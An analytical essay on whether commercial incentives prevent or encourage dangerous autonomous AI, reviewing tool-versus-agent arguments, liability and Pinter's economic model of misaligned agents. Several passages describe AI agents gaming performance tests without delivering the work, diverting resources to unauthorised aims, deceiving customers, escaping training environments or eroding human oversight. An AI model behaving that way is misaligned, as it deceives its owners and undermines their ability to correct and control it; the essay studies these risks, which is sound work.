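# Can dangerous autonomous AI be built if commercial incentives do not favour it?

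## What the question asks

Dangerous autonomous AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can pursue long tasks without human direction and cause large-scale harm while doing so, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure for advanced AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts. So it matters a good deal whether the profit motive makes such a system more or less likely.

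Some people expect markets to prevent dangerous autonomous AI. They argue that a system that escapes its owner's control is useless to the owner and may ruin them, so nobody will pay to build one. Others expect it to be built anyway, because the abilities that make a system dangerous may arrive together with abilities customers pay for, competitors may push one another into risks that none of them would take alone, and governments or private enthusiasts may fund it where customers won't. The two sides disagree partly on substance and partly because "build" and "incentives do not favour it" can each mean several things.

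### Capability, tendency and deployment

A capability is something a system is able to do, while a tendency, which researchers often call a propensity, is something it is inclined to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an AI model, makes the same distinction, defining capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may show along the way. Capability is a poor guide to how a model will behave, at least among the models tested in two studies. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave when they have access to dangerous tools, compared each model's safety score with its place in a public ranking of general language ability and found a correlation of only about 0.10. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities still differed, in predictable ways, when they differed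 in traits such as aversion to risk.

A misaligned system tends to pursue something other than what its developer or user intended. Large-scale harm does not require misalignment, since a perfectly obedient system is also dangerous if a terrorist controls it.

The third matter is deployment, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines as the point where a system moves out of the laboratory into a position of real-world influence. This includes use inside the company that made it, which outsiders rarely see. Deployment also affects how much a capability matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a narrow ability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities may add up to effective action in the right workflow.

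Suppose a firm trains an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal rather than only answering when asked, to repair faults in large computer networks. In testing, the agent is as good at breaking into networks as at repairing them, and it sometimes breaks in without being asked. Insurers refuse to cover it, hospitals and banks refuse to buy it, and the firm cancels the launch. Commercial incentives have kept the agent off the market, as optimists expect, but the firm has still built a dangerous autonomous AI. The agent remains on the firm's servers, where an employee may use it, a thief may copy it, or the managers may revive it when a rival releases something similar. Carlsmith adds the possibility of "unintentional deployment", in which a system gets out of its training environment before anyone has decided to release it.

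### Three ways for incentives to be unfavourable

A commercial incentive is the profit a developer expects from a system, now or later, less the costs and losses the developer itself bears. The weakest way to deny that there is one for dangerous autonomous AI is to say that no customer wants the dangerous trait for its own sake. Leaving aside armies and criminals, this is surely true, and it settles very little. Carlsmith's comparison is with tables. If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest thing to make them from, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would be as happy or happier with one that does not burn. The counterpart in AI is a by-product capability, an ability that appears because a developer trained for something else. Carlsmith suggests, for instance, that a system trained only to predict text might come to make and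 execute plans without its designers expecting this or being able to tell. (Whether customers want agents at all, or would do as well with tools, is a separate dispute.)

A much stronger claim is that the system as a whole would lose its developer money once the developer counts its own losses. Two of Carlsmith's examples give this some support. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also expects that if nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the result will be a shortage of profitable robots rather than many cats killed by robots. But losses remove a firm's commercial reason to go on only if the firm knows they are coming and expects them soon enough to care. Carlsmith notes that a system that will misbehave later may still earn money in the meantime.

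The claim may instead concern the whole industry. Frontier models, which are among the most capable that exist at a given time, might stop being profitable to make for reasons unrelated to danger. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves the world's central banks, observed in a September speech that the AI boom is increasingly financed by debt, particularly private credit, rather than earnings. BIS also listed the sustainability of AI investment among the pressure points for the world economy in its annual economic report that year.

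Whether anyone builds the network-repair agent depends on the case. Customers want the repairs, so the firm builds it even though none of them wants its ability to break into networks. If the firm expects lawsuits to wipe out the revenue from repairs, it does not build the agent. If investors abandon the industry, the firm cannot pay for training, whatever lawsuits it expects, but an army that already has a model of similar strength can continue the work and may even be able to buy computer chips more cheaply. Anyone who concludes that nobody will build the agent because "incentives do not favour it" therefore needs to specify which case they mean.

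### A condition for building

The considerations so far fit into one line. A developer builds a system when

B + N > C + L

B is the expected commercial return, including revenue from the system and any later gains, such as a lead over rivals. N is the most the developer would pay to satisfy its non-commercial motives, which puts it on the same scale as the other terms. These motives are any reasons to build other than profit, such as military advantage, prestige, ideology, curiosity or malice. C is the cost of building. L is the share of the expected harm that the developer bears.

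The commercial incentive is then B − C − L. When it is negative, whether the system can be built depends on whether N is large enough to make up the difference. These terms also distinguish the three claims of the last few paragraphs. If no customer wants the dangerous trait, the trait adds nothing to B, but B may still be enormous for other reasons. If the system is a losing product, B is smaller than C + L. If frontier development has stopped paying, B is smaller than C alone, so the incentive is negative even without L.

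Some motives are hard to sort into B or N. Carlsmith's list of reasons a developer might deploy AI includes profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, the momentum of discovery, keeping up with a competitor and getting there first. Keeping up with a competitor belongs under B if the developer fears losing sales, but under N if it fears losing a war.

All four terms are the developer's own estimates, and an overconfident developer will put L too low. The condition also covers only willingness, but the developer must be able to obtain C too. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates willingness from ability when he sets out the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. He notes, citing Cremer and Kemp, that one may grant that powerful agentic systems are feasible and still deny that any actor with the means to build them will have strong incentives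 to do so. This is the right form for the sceptical position, but it is demanding, because a single exception among those actors is enough for the system to exist.

The developer's own expected loss, L, can be smaller than the total expected harm because a firm cannot lose more than its assets. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $5 billion. A firm with assets of $20 billion has an expected loss of at most $200 million, or 4 per cent of the total. The other 96 per cent is external harm, the part of the expected damage that falls on people other than the developer. If the firm expects to make $1 billion after costs, it has an incentive to build the system even though doing so would, on average, leave the world as a whole worse off.

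A developer can lose more than money, since its staff may die in the catastrophe and may care about the strangers who would die with them. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that even this may not be enough to stop them. In its example, a person must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off, which would badly damage her career. The person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. If calling it off would end her career, she has reason to do so only if the future of humanity is worth more than a hundred careers to her, and she values it at less than ten. She has even less reason to stop if she believes that someone else will deploy a similar model anyway, or if the harm is decades away, because people discount distant harms. Pinter's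 *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) makes an economic version of the point, in which prices restrain misbehaving AI agents but each investor treats the risk of a shared disaster as given.

One serious reply is that in the very worst cases the developer's own loss could be large and immediate. Carlsmith thinks this is an important difference from climate change, where emitters suffer little and late. Everyone who works on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. So L may be a tiny fraction of the total harm and still be big enough to stop a sane person. I think this reply works where the developer believes that its own system carries a substantial risk. It works less well where each system adds only a little risk and the danger builds up over many developers, which is the case that worries Carlsmith. Market structure will then matter a great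 deal, meaning how many developers there are, how large they are and how the means of development are divided among them.

### What goes into C

Developers make a frontier model in stages that differ greatly in cost. The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This makes pretraining expensive, and few organisations can buy or rent compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models, on that scale. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

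Developers then train the model further, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good results and penalises bad ones. People may judge the results, or a program may do so where a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics and programming. The model may need a great many attempts, and for an agent a single attempt can run to hundreds of steps. Somebody also has to devise the tasks and the means of checking them. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour, and add that teaching models to reason step by step has made it more expensive. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

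The last ingredient is scaffolding, the software that lets a model act. It gives the model a goal, carries out the model's reply (such as a command to run or a web page to open), then returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. It may also store notes for the model to use later. One competent programmer can write scaffolding without any further training of the model, although each step the agent takes still uses some compute. Scaffolding cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. But a company that has trained a model good enough to sell as a tool may already have paid for most of what an agent needs, and somebody else can add the rest.

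How easily somebody else can do so depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall open weights after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Open weights have a large effect on the build condition, because the original developer has already paid the full C. The next person pays only for hardware, scaffolding and perhaps some additional training, so a modest N may be enough even with no B.

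### What evidence can show about each term

No single kind of evidence covers all four terms. Arguments about what customers want are relevant to B, and to whether dangerous abilities come with profitable ones, but they do not provide numerical estimates. Economic models are better suited to L because they specify who bears each loss and how competition changes the choice. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about how AI systems and investors behave.

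Funding records give the best figures for C and show who pays it, but they are weaker evidence of why. A ministry may fund AI in the hope of economic growth, and a company may spend its shareholders' money on its founder's ideology, so the split between B and N is partly a matter of inference. Cost trends show how quickly the number of possible builders is growing, but not whether any of them wants to build something dangerous.

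The most useful evidence for N is probably the history of other technologies, which includes cases where people built dangerous things without seeking profit. Choosing the right comparison is difficult, though. Carlsmith points out that pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, with no evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard.

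Tests and incidents help show how much harm to expect, and whether a dangerous capability has arrived as a by-product, at no extra cost. They are better evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails to break into a network may have had the wrong scaffolding or too few attempts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, states that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

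The remaining evidence is how developers behave under commercial pressure, which is the closest we can get to directly observing how they weigh L against B. But a firm may delay a product because it fears the harm, the regulator or a bad review. It may also have already built the capability, since the delay applies only to deployment.

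## Does the market favour autonomous systems?

A developer's expected earnings from an autonomous system depend on whether customers want one. The firm with the network-repair system could sell it as an agent that finds faults and fixes them overnight, or as a tool that lists the faults and leaves the repairs to an engineer. If hospitals and banks would pay as much for the tool, the firm has little commercial reason to build the agent.

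*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion, traces this dispute to 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research institute that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents, and he expected AGI to be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car.

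Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then explains that action to the user, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, so they could choose to build the tool. But the same separation makes it easy to turn a good tool into an agent, because a customer only has to replace the explanation with a command. If both versions are easy to make, which one gets built depends heavily on what people will pay for.

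### Why customers might pay for agents

The best-known economic argument for agents comes from Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It starts from the claim that people settle for advice when machines cannot do the whole job. Drivers want to arrive, and they look at directions only because the car cannot take them there by itself. Investors want profits more than advice about a stock, especially if the advice is useful for only a few microseconds.

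The next premise is that people slow machines down, and that this matters more as the machines improve. Suppose the AI takes nine minutes to work out a repair and an engineer takes one minute to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole job falls from ten minutes to 1.9, and the engineer now accounts for more than half of it. In general, if approval takes up a share h of the original time and the AI becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

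1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/h, which is ten in the example, however fast the AI becomes. This is Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where faster AI can at most double the trading speed of a firm whose staff cause half the delay in each decision.

The delay might still be worthwhile if the engineer caught the AI's mistakes. Gwern argues that people catch fewer mistakes as the AI improves, and eventually cause more than they correct. His main example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to look for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings.

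But chess is an unusually favourable case. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games to find its weaknesses. A bad network repair may not cause trouble for months, so the hospital will find it much harder to tell whether its engineer is still useful. Even in aviation, where investigators study accidents closely, Gwern claims only that it is unclear whether human pilots make flights safer overall.

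The last economic premise is that if agents are faster and at least as good, firms that keep a person in the loop will lose business to firms that don't. Gwern accepts that regulation and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. For example, an image classifier that has seen ninety-nine dogs and one cat would learn more if it could ask for more cats. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself. There is also a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always choose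 to only answer questions.

This part of the argument supports less than it may seem to, because a firm can let its AI choose its own practice material and still sell the result as a tool. AlphaGo's actions were moves on a simulated board, and the classifier's action was a request for photographs. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, and that the more of those surroundings it controls, the more it can do. Even if that is right, it does not follow that the benefit of every extra bit of control outweighs the drawbacks. The proof also assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when it should not act. For a dangerous system, collecting that data could be very harmful, since the most useful examples would be disasters.

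### A prediction about people

All of this could be true without autonomous systems being inevitable. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) expects superintelligent systems to be goal-directed by default, because of arguments from economic efficiency. Roughly, a goal-directed system considers many actions and chooses the one whose consequences best serve its goal. People want AI to help them achieve their own goals, which they can often describe as outcomes. Once AI is much better than they are at choosing how to reach those outcomes, it makes sense to delegate most of the choices to it. A system that searches for plans may also find one that nobody had thought of.

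But Shah thinks this default is "not set in stone", because a programmer can write intelligent software that selects actions without any goal. Many writers had supposed that any sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals. They relied on coherence arguments, which show that someone whose preferences break certain rules can be exploited, for example by accepting a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Shah replies that these arguments apply only to something that already has preferences. If Shah is right, the rise of goal-directed AI depends on what people choose to build, and they might choose differently if something else worked as well.

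In one alternative that Shah describes, a planner spends an hour making a plan, and a separate system spends an hour carrying out the next step, then leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Together they could complete a long project, although neither has a goal that extends beyond its own hour. A customer who wanted the project done might not care whether the system doing it had longer-term goals.

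Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, objected in the discussion of the essay that goal-directed agents are economically efficient without extra work. The alternatives have to be both efficient and safe, and competition may push their makers towards something very like a goal-directed agent anyway. Shah replied that any chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient. This is true if the developer takes the catastrophe into account when judging efficiency. Shah acknowledged that people might underestimate the risk, or build the system anyway because they were in a race, but hoped that researchers could convince them of the danger.

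### Why bounded services might be enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that customers need general-purpose agents at all. He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Customers will keep asking for new services, but meeting that demand only requires a good way of developing them, and AI can increasingly do the development too. The development system can remain separate from its products, so nobody needs to put all these abilities into one agent that modifies itself and pursues its own plans in the world.

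Drexler still expects agents with stable, limited abilities to be among the services on sale. The network-repair agent could be one, if it repaired the machines on a list and had no other access. He thinks the open-ended agent has no compelling practical value, partly because a collection of services would be easier to test. A hospital could replace one component, compare the work of competing suppliers, or pay for a second system to look for faults in the first.

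In medical research, for example, a single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or experiment on people against their will. Drexler points out that medical research consists of many tasks, from building models of cells to deciding which proposals to fund, and that different systems could do them. Human oversight of the riskier parts is compulsory, so a product that removed it would fail to do the job.

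Drexler answers the point about speed by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and financial trading require responses too fast for people, so competition will push people to let AI control them. A government planning its defence policy, or a board choosing which business to enter, has more time. If an AI can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and the people in charge can choose one without losing much. They can also approve a plan that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

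Amdahl's law helps to show when people can stay in charge of strategy without causing much delay. If a board takes a day to approve a plan that takes a year to carry out, it adds less than 0.3 per cent to the total time. But if AI cuts that year to a day, the board's approval takes up half the total. The case for keeping people in charge is therefore weaker where AI also speeds up the rest of the work, and strongest where something else is slow, such as a clinical trial or the construction of a factory.

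Drexler nevertheless expects someone to build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see it exist, some of them out of scientific curiosity. In the terms of the build condition, B may be small for the open-ended agent, but N is not zero, and the spread of cheap AI services would reduce C. Drexler also considers it a particularly difficult problem that someone might build an agent simply to make as much money as it can. That motive is commercial. A company may have no use for a machine with such an open-ended aim, but an individual who wants to be rich could find it very attractive.

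### How much agency is worth paying for

Customers could choose something between a list of faults and an agent that will do anything to keep the network running. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a range of thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. A machine much further along the range would build a mining empire if that helped to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards a result less single-mindedly than this, and thinks that weak ones may be enough for many purposes. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a very large number of simple rules, with no tendency to look for new ways of making houses tidy.

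Companies have a commercial reason to stop somewhere along this range, because people cannot describe exactly what they want. If even a small mistake in the description makes a powerful maximiser do something terrible, lesser versions of the same problem will annoy or harm users long before then. So Grace expects the most profitable system to achieve much of what its users want without side effects that make it not worth having. As modest evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market will probably still provide more agency than is best for society, because some side effects will fall on people other than the users.

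*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that economic pressure clearly favours systems that reliably achieve outcomes. This is a good answer to the example of the tidying robot, whose rules may work until the owner moves the furniture. A robot that can cope with the new arrangement is worth more, as is a network-repair agent that can handle a fault nobody has seen before. Customers' demand for reliability can therefore push developers some way towards building a maximiser, even if customers do not want one.

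One reply is that "reliably" already includes control. Cars have become much more powerful over the last century and also safer, because buyers want power that they can direct. Similarly, a hospital would not consider an agent reliable, or pay for it, if it fixed the network one day and locked the staff out the next. This reply seems correct but incomplete, because a system can be reliable for its owner and still harm everyone else. If a sales agent meets its targets every month by deceiving elderly people, its owner may have no complaint about its reliability.

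Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors for businesses to buy it, so companies will have their own reasons to control it. They also think regulation should strengthen those reasons. They predict that people will keep supervising AI and that this work will take up a growing share of jobs. Their analysis excludes military AI.

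Their argument is convincing about faults that happen often. Suppose a bank tries out an agent on a thousand repairs. If the agent does something harmful once in every hundred repairs, the bank will see this about ten times and cancel the contract. If it does so once in every hundred thousand repairs, there is about a 99 per cent chance that the trial will show nothing wrong. An agent that sells well might then carry out a million repairs a year, with about ten harmful failures among them. Buyers can reject a product only for faults they know about, and the faults that matter most here may be very rare. (Whether prices and liability can make up for this is a question for the economic models.)

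### Selling something that does not act

Some researchers would prefer to build the most capable AI systems without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes, then answer questions and report how uncertain it is. It would have no goals in the world. People could use it to speed up research, or to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

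One objection is that other companies would still sell agents. Gwern expects competitive markets and armies to penalise systems that lack agency, and adds that because people's preferences differ, some will use agents whatever others decide. A buyer might also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting its answer to software that performs the action. Karnofsky's two programs allow the same substitution.

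The objection is strongest when the Scientist AI is meant to replace agents. If it were used to check agents instead, it would not have to compete with them for customers. A bank that buys an agent also has a reason to buy something that stops the agent from emptying the bank's accounts. How much the bank would pay would depend on how often the checker blocked useful work. But this use would also make agents safer to sell, so it may increase their number.

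### What people have bought

Trading is the clearest commercial test of whether a known danger deters people from using autonomous systems. In 2012 a fault in its trading software lost the American trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. Gwern did not find this very surprising, since a high-frequency trading firm could not stay profitable with many people checking its decisions. Having few people involved also made it harder to understand the problem and step in before the losses grew. Traders kept using automated trading after this, even though a large, immediate loss borne by the firm itself is the kind that ought to discourage recklessness.

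This is good evidence that firms will risk severe losses for speed, but weaker evidence that they want open-ended agents. A trading program may make decisions without human approval, but it can take only a few kinds of action, mostly placing and cancelling orders. Such a program fits Drexler's account of tactical decisions at least as well as it fits Gwern's prediction.

Military drones are a different test, because an air force does not seek profit. Gwern reports that the US Air Force had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough drone pilots, and sees signs that operational pressure was slowly turning the pilots' decisions into a formality. Officials had insisted that a person would always remain in control, but by 2019, according to Gwern, papers from the Pentagon were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The shortage of staff mattered here as well as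 the speed of the machines. An organisation may therefore reduce human control even when its official policy is to keep it.

Buyers can also have a practical reason to do without a connection to the operator. Remote control uses a lot of communications capacity, and an enemy may jam the signal. A drone submarine that has to stay silent cannot get permission before it acts. The navy that buys it still wants it to follow orders, but is paying partly for its ability to operate out of contact, so its operators will not have the usual means of correcting a mistake.

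Language models are the closest thing yet to the systems people worry about. The first commercial chatbots answered questions, much as Karnofsky had predicted, but Gwern observed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict text, was already good at imitating agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence, says that the labs are now trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The page is advocacy, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do all sell agents that can write and run software.

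This counts against a possibility Grace described in 2022. In that scenario, most demand was for systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and only a small part of the economy used anything very agentic. Relying on a lack of interest in agents now looks too hopeful. Her more general claim has held up better, since a coding agent can be useful without trying to control everything that might affect its code.

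Sales of agents are also weaker evidence than they seem of how much freedom customers want agents to have. Coding agents commonly let users decide whether the software must ask before it runs a command, and sellers probably offer both settings because customers want different ones. A programmer may let an agent act without approval on a spare computer but require approval for any change to a bank's records, and a count of sales would not distinguish between the two uses.

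### Autonomy without control

People use "control" to mean several things. A hospital may want to approve each repair to its network, or to be able to stop the agent and undo its work. It also wants the agent to be trying to fix the network, not doing something else that only looks like fixing it. Gwern's argument about delay is a reason for the hospital to give up approving each repair, but not a reason to want an agent that it cannot stop or that is pursuing some other aim.

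These forms of control depend on one another. An engineer who approves every repair knows what the agent is doing and is likely to notice if it starts behaving strangely. After a year without approving anything, the engineer may still have a button that stops the agent but no longer know when to press it. Gwern compares this to drivers who follow their satellite navigation until they can no longer tell when it is wrong. The hospital lost some control by paying for faster repairs, even though it never asked for an agent beyond its control.

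How far this goes depends on whether buyers can control the agent in other ways without much expense or delay. The hospital could limit the agent to certain machines, keep copies of everything it changes, or have a second system watch it. None of these has to slow the work as much as requiring an engineer's approval. If these controls work well, buyers can get most of the benefits of autonomy without much of the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if they prevent only ordinary mistakes, buyers may be satisfied while rarer, more serious dangers remain.

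Another difficulty Drexler identifies is that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. Several limited services might behave like a single agent once connected, even though no supplier designed or sold one. For example, a hospital might buy software that plans repairs from one company, software that carries them out from another, and software that decides which faults matter most from a third. If the hospital connects all three, it could end up with an agent that nobody has tested as a whole.

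A customer's controls also cover only that customer's copy of the model. The hospital can insist that its agent touch only the hospital's machines, and the firm will lose the sale if it refuses. But the firm keeps the original model and can give it different permissions for the next customer.

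## Can prices and liability restrain dangerous AI?

A bank that has tried out an agent on a thousand repairs is unlikely to have seen a fault that occurs once in a hundred thousand, so it will not ask for a discount because of it. Prices might still restrain the agent, or lawsuits might restrain its developer, even when customers have noticed nothing wrong. Pinter, an economist at BIS, has modelled how prices could restrain an agent and why they might fail to.

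### How prices affect a misaligned agent

In the model, each firm owns some AI capacity, *A*, and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent puts *a* units into useful work and diverts *b* units to an unauthorised task, so *a* + *b* = *A*. In the running example, a software firm's agent spends some of its computing capacity on passing performance tests without delivering the software the firm wanted. The owner knows the agent is inclined to do this but cannot dictate the split. After the agent has chosen, the owner hires engineers to work with the useful part.

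The agent chooses b to make this sum as large as possible:

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π(A − b) is the firm's profit when A − b units are left for useful work. f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. This score is worth nothing to the owner, and it rises more slowly as b grows. X is the total capacity that agents divert across all firms.

Finally, m(X) is the share of profits that people can expect to keep. It can be less than one because diversion may cause a disaster that hits every firm at once. (One of Pinter's examples of agents harming outsiders is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) If q(X) is the probability of the disaster and ρ is the share of output that survives it, then

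m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρq(X)

For example, a one-in-four chance of losing four-fifths of output gives m = 0.8.

The agent keeps diverting capacity until one more unit would add no more to its score than it takes away from expected profit. Pinter uses the score f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight on the unauthorised task and b₀ sets how quickly the gain from further diversion fades. If the agent diverts anything, the amount is

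b = ψ / (m × marginal profit) − b₀

where marginal profit is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity.

Suppose ψ = 1.2, b₀ = 0.1 and the firm has one unit of capacity. With a marginal profit of 2 and no risk of disaster (m = 1), the agent diverts 1.2/2 − 0.1 = 0.5 units. If marginal profit rises to 3, it diverts 0.3. If marginal profit stays at 2 but m falls to 0.8, it diverts 0.65. The marginal profits here are chosen for illustration, but in the model they depend on wages and on what all the agents do.

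Prices restrain diversion through wages. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers. The number of engineers is fixed, so wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all. Because useful AI is scarcer and the labour that goes with it is cheaper, marginal profit rises. Profit is part of the agent's objective, so the agent diverts less than it would at the old wage. If ψ is small enough, it diverts nothing, so a misaligned agent may still behave well.

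This restraint is narrow. It depends on the agent giving some weight to its owner's profits, and an agent that maximised only its score would divert everything at any wage. Output, wages and total profits all still fall, so no one is better off than if the agents had diverted nothing. The restraint also concerns agents that firms already own, so it gives developers no direct reason not to build them.

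### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

The disaster destroys profits but not the agent's score. For example, a coding agent that passes a test today keeps the credit even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. Diversion makes the disaster more likely, so agents that expect a lot of diversion elsewhere expect less profit from useful work. The unauthorised task then becomes more attractive by comparison, which encourages more diversion. The effect would disappear if the disaster reduced the score in the same proportion as profits.

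Pinter sets the probability of disaster at q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the share of capacity that agents divert and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. An equilibrium is a level of diversion that agents will choose if they all expect it. In one illustration, with ξ = 5 and a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output, there are equilibria at about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of capacity. The middle one is unstable, because any small error in what agents expect leads to a larger one. Of the other two, the formula gives a 14 per cent chance of disaster at 3 per cent diversion, while disaster is almost certain at 87 per cent.

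The firms, agents and technology are the same in both outcomes, and only the expectations differ. The good outcome disappears if ψ rises by a little under a fifth, leaving only an equilibrium with very high diversion. In such an economy, a few years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what slightly worse agents would do.

### Too much investment, or too little

In deciding how much AI capacity to install, each firm allows for what its own agent will divert, but treats wages and the risk of disaster as given because it is too small to change either. When all firms expand together, they bid up wages. This makes useful work less profitable, so agents divert more and the risk rises for everyone. In Pinter's illustration, each firm installs one unit of capacity, though about 0.86 would be best for people. The excess capacity causes external harm, since most of the added risk falls on others.

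The answer can be the opposite when there are two industries. Suppose people want a product that combines software with a device. If device makers install more AI, they make more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so the agents in software firms return some capacity to useful work. This can reduce total diversion even if the device makers' own agents divert a little more. Device makers get no reward for improving the behaviour of software firms' agents, so they invest too little in AI.

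Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the unauthorised tasks. A small expansion of the second industry made people better off in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14. The exception disappears when buyers can easily replace one good with the other. The exception also makes policy harder, because in the main example a tax on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other. An equal tax on both helped in all 27 cases.

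Owners could instead pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests. Shifting a little money from new capacity to checking makes people better off in the one-industry model. But adding checking without cutting capacity may not make them better off, because it makes AI more productive, which raises wages and brings back some of the diversion.

Pinter chose the numbers in these illustrations. To get a rough idea of realistic values, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over a year and estimate how much capacity agents would divert, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted a tenth of it, and how much income would survive. Each of the twelve sets of central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with 1 to 7 per cent of capacity diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of disaster. The language models also described 36 scenarios,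 two of which implied chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent.

The central results are reassuring, but the low level of diversion comes mostly from the inputs. The language models estimated how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk, and the calculation added at most 0.13 percentage points to those estimates. The twelve sets of estimates are also unlikely to be independent, since they come from only four models, which probably learned from much of the same text. Measurements of how real agents respond to prices would be much better evidence.

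### Who pays for the harm

The owners in Pinter's model ignore their effect on the shared risk because each owner's effect is tiny. AI Impacts argues that customers may do the same even if they know a system is dangerous. In one example, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. She believes the AI lawyer has bad motives and that using such systems slowly takes power away from humanity, and she cares about this loss. But her one purchase makes almost no difference, and avoiding it would cost her $9,900. If millions of people reason this way, the developer will have a large market.

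A dangerous AI system is easier to profit from when its harm is delayed. A coal company might profit for years from a system that mines aggressively, and the system might do serious damage only once it controls enough resources. AI Impacts claims only that knowledge of the danger is unlikely to remove the incentive reliably. That knowledge could still deter many people, particularly where a single decision carries a large risk.

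Liability is the standard legal remedy for this problem, because it makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. If courts worked perfectly and developers could always pay, external harm would become part of L, the developer's own expected loss. Bankruptcy is one reason liability falls short of this. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. Studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence that such firms take less care, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

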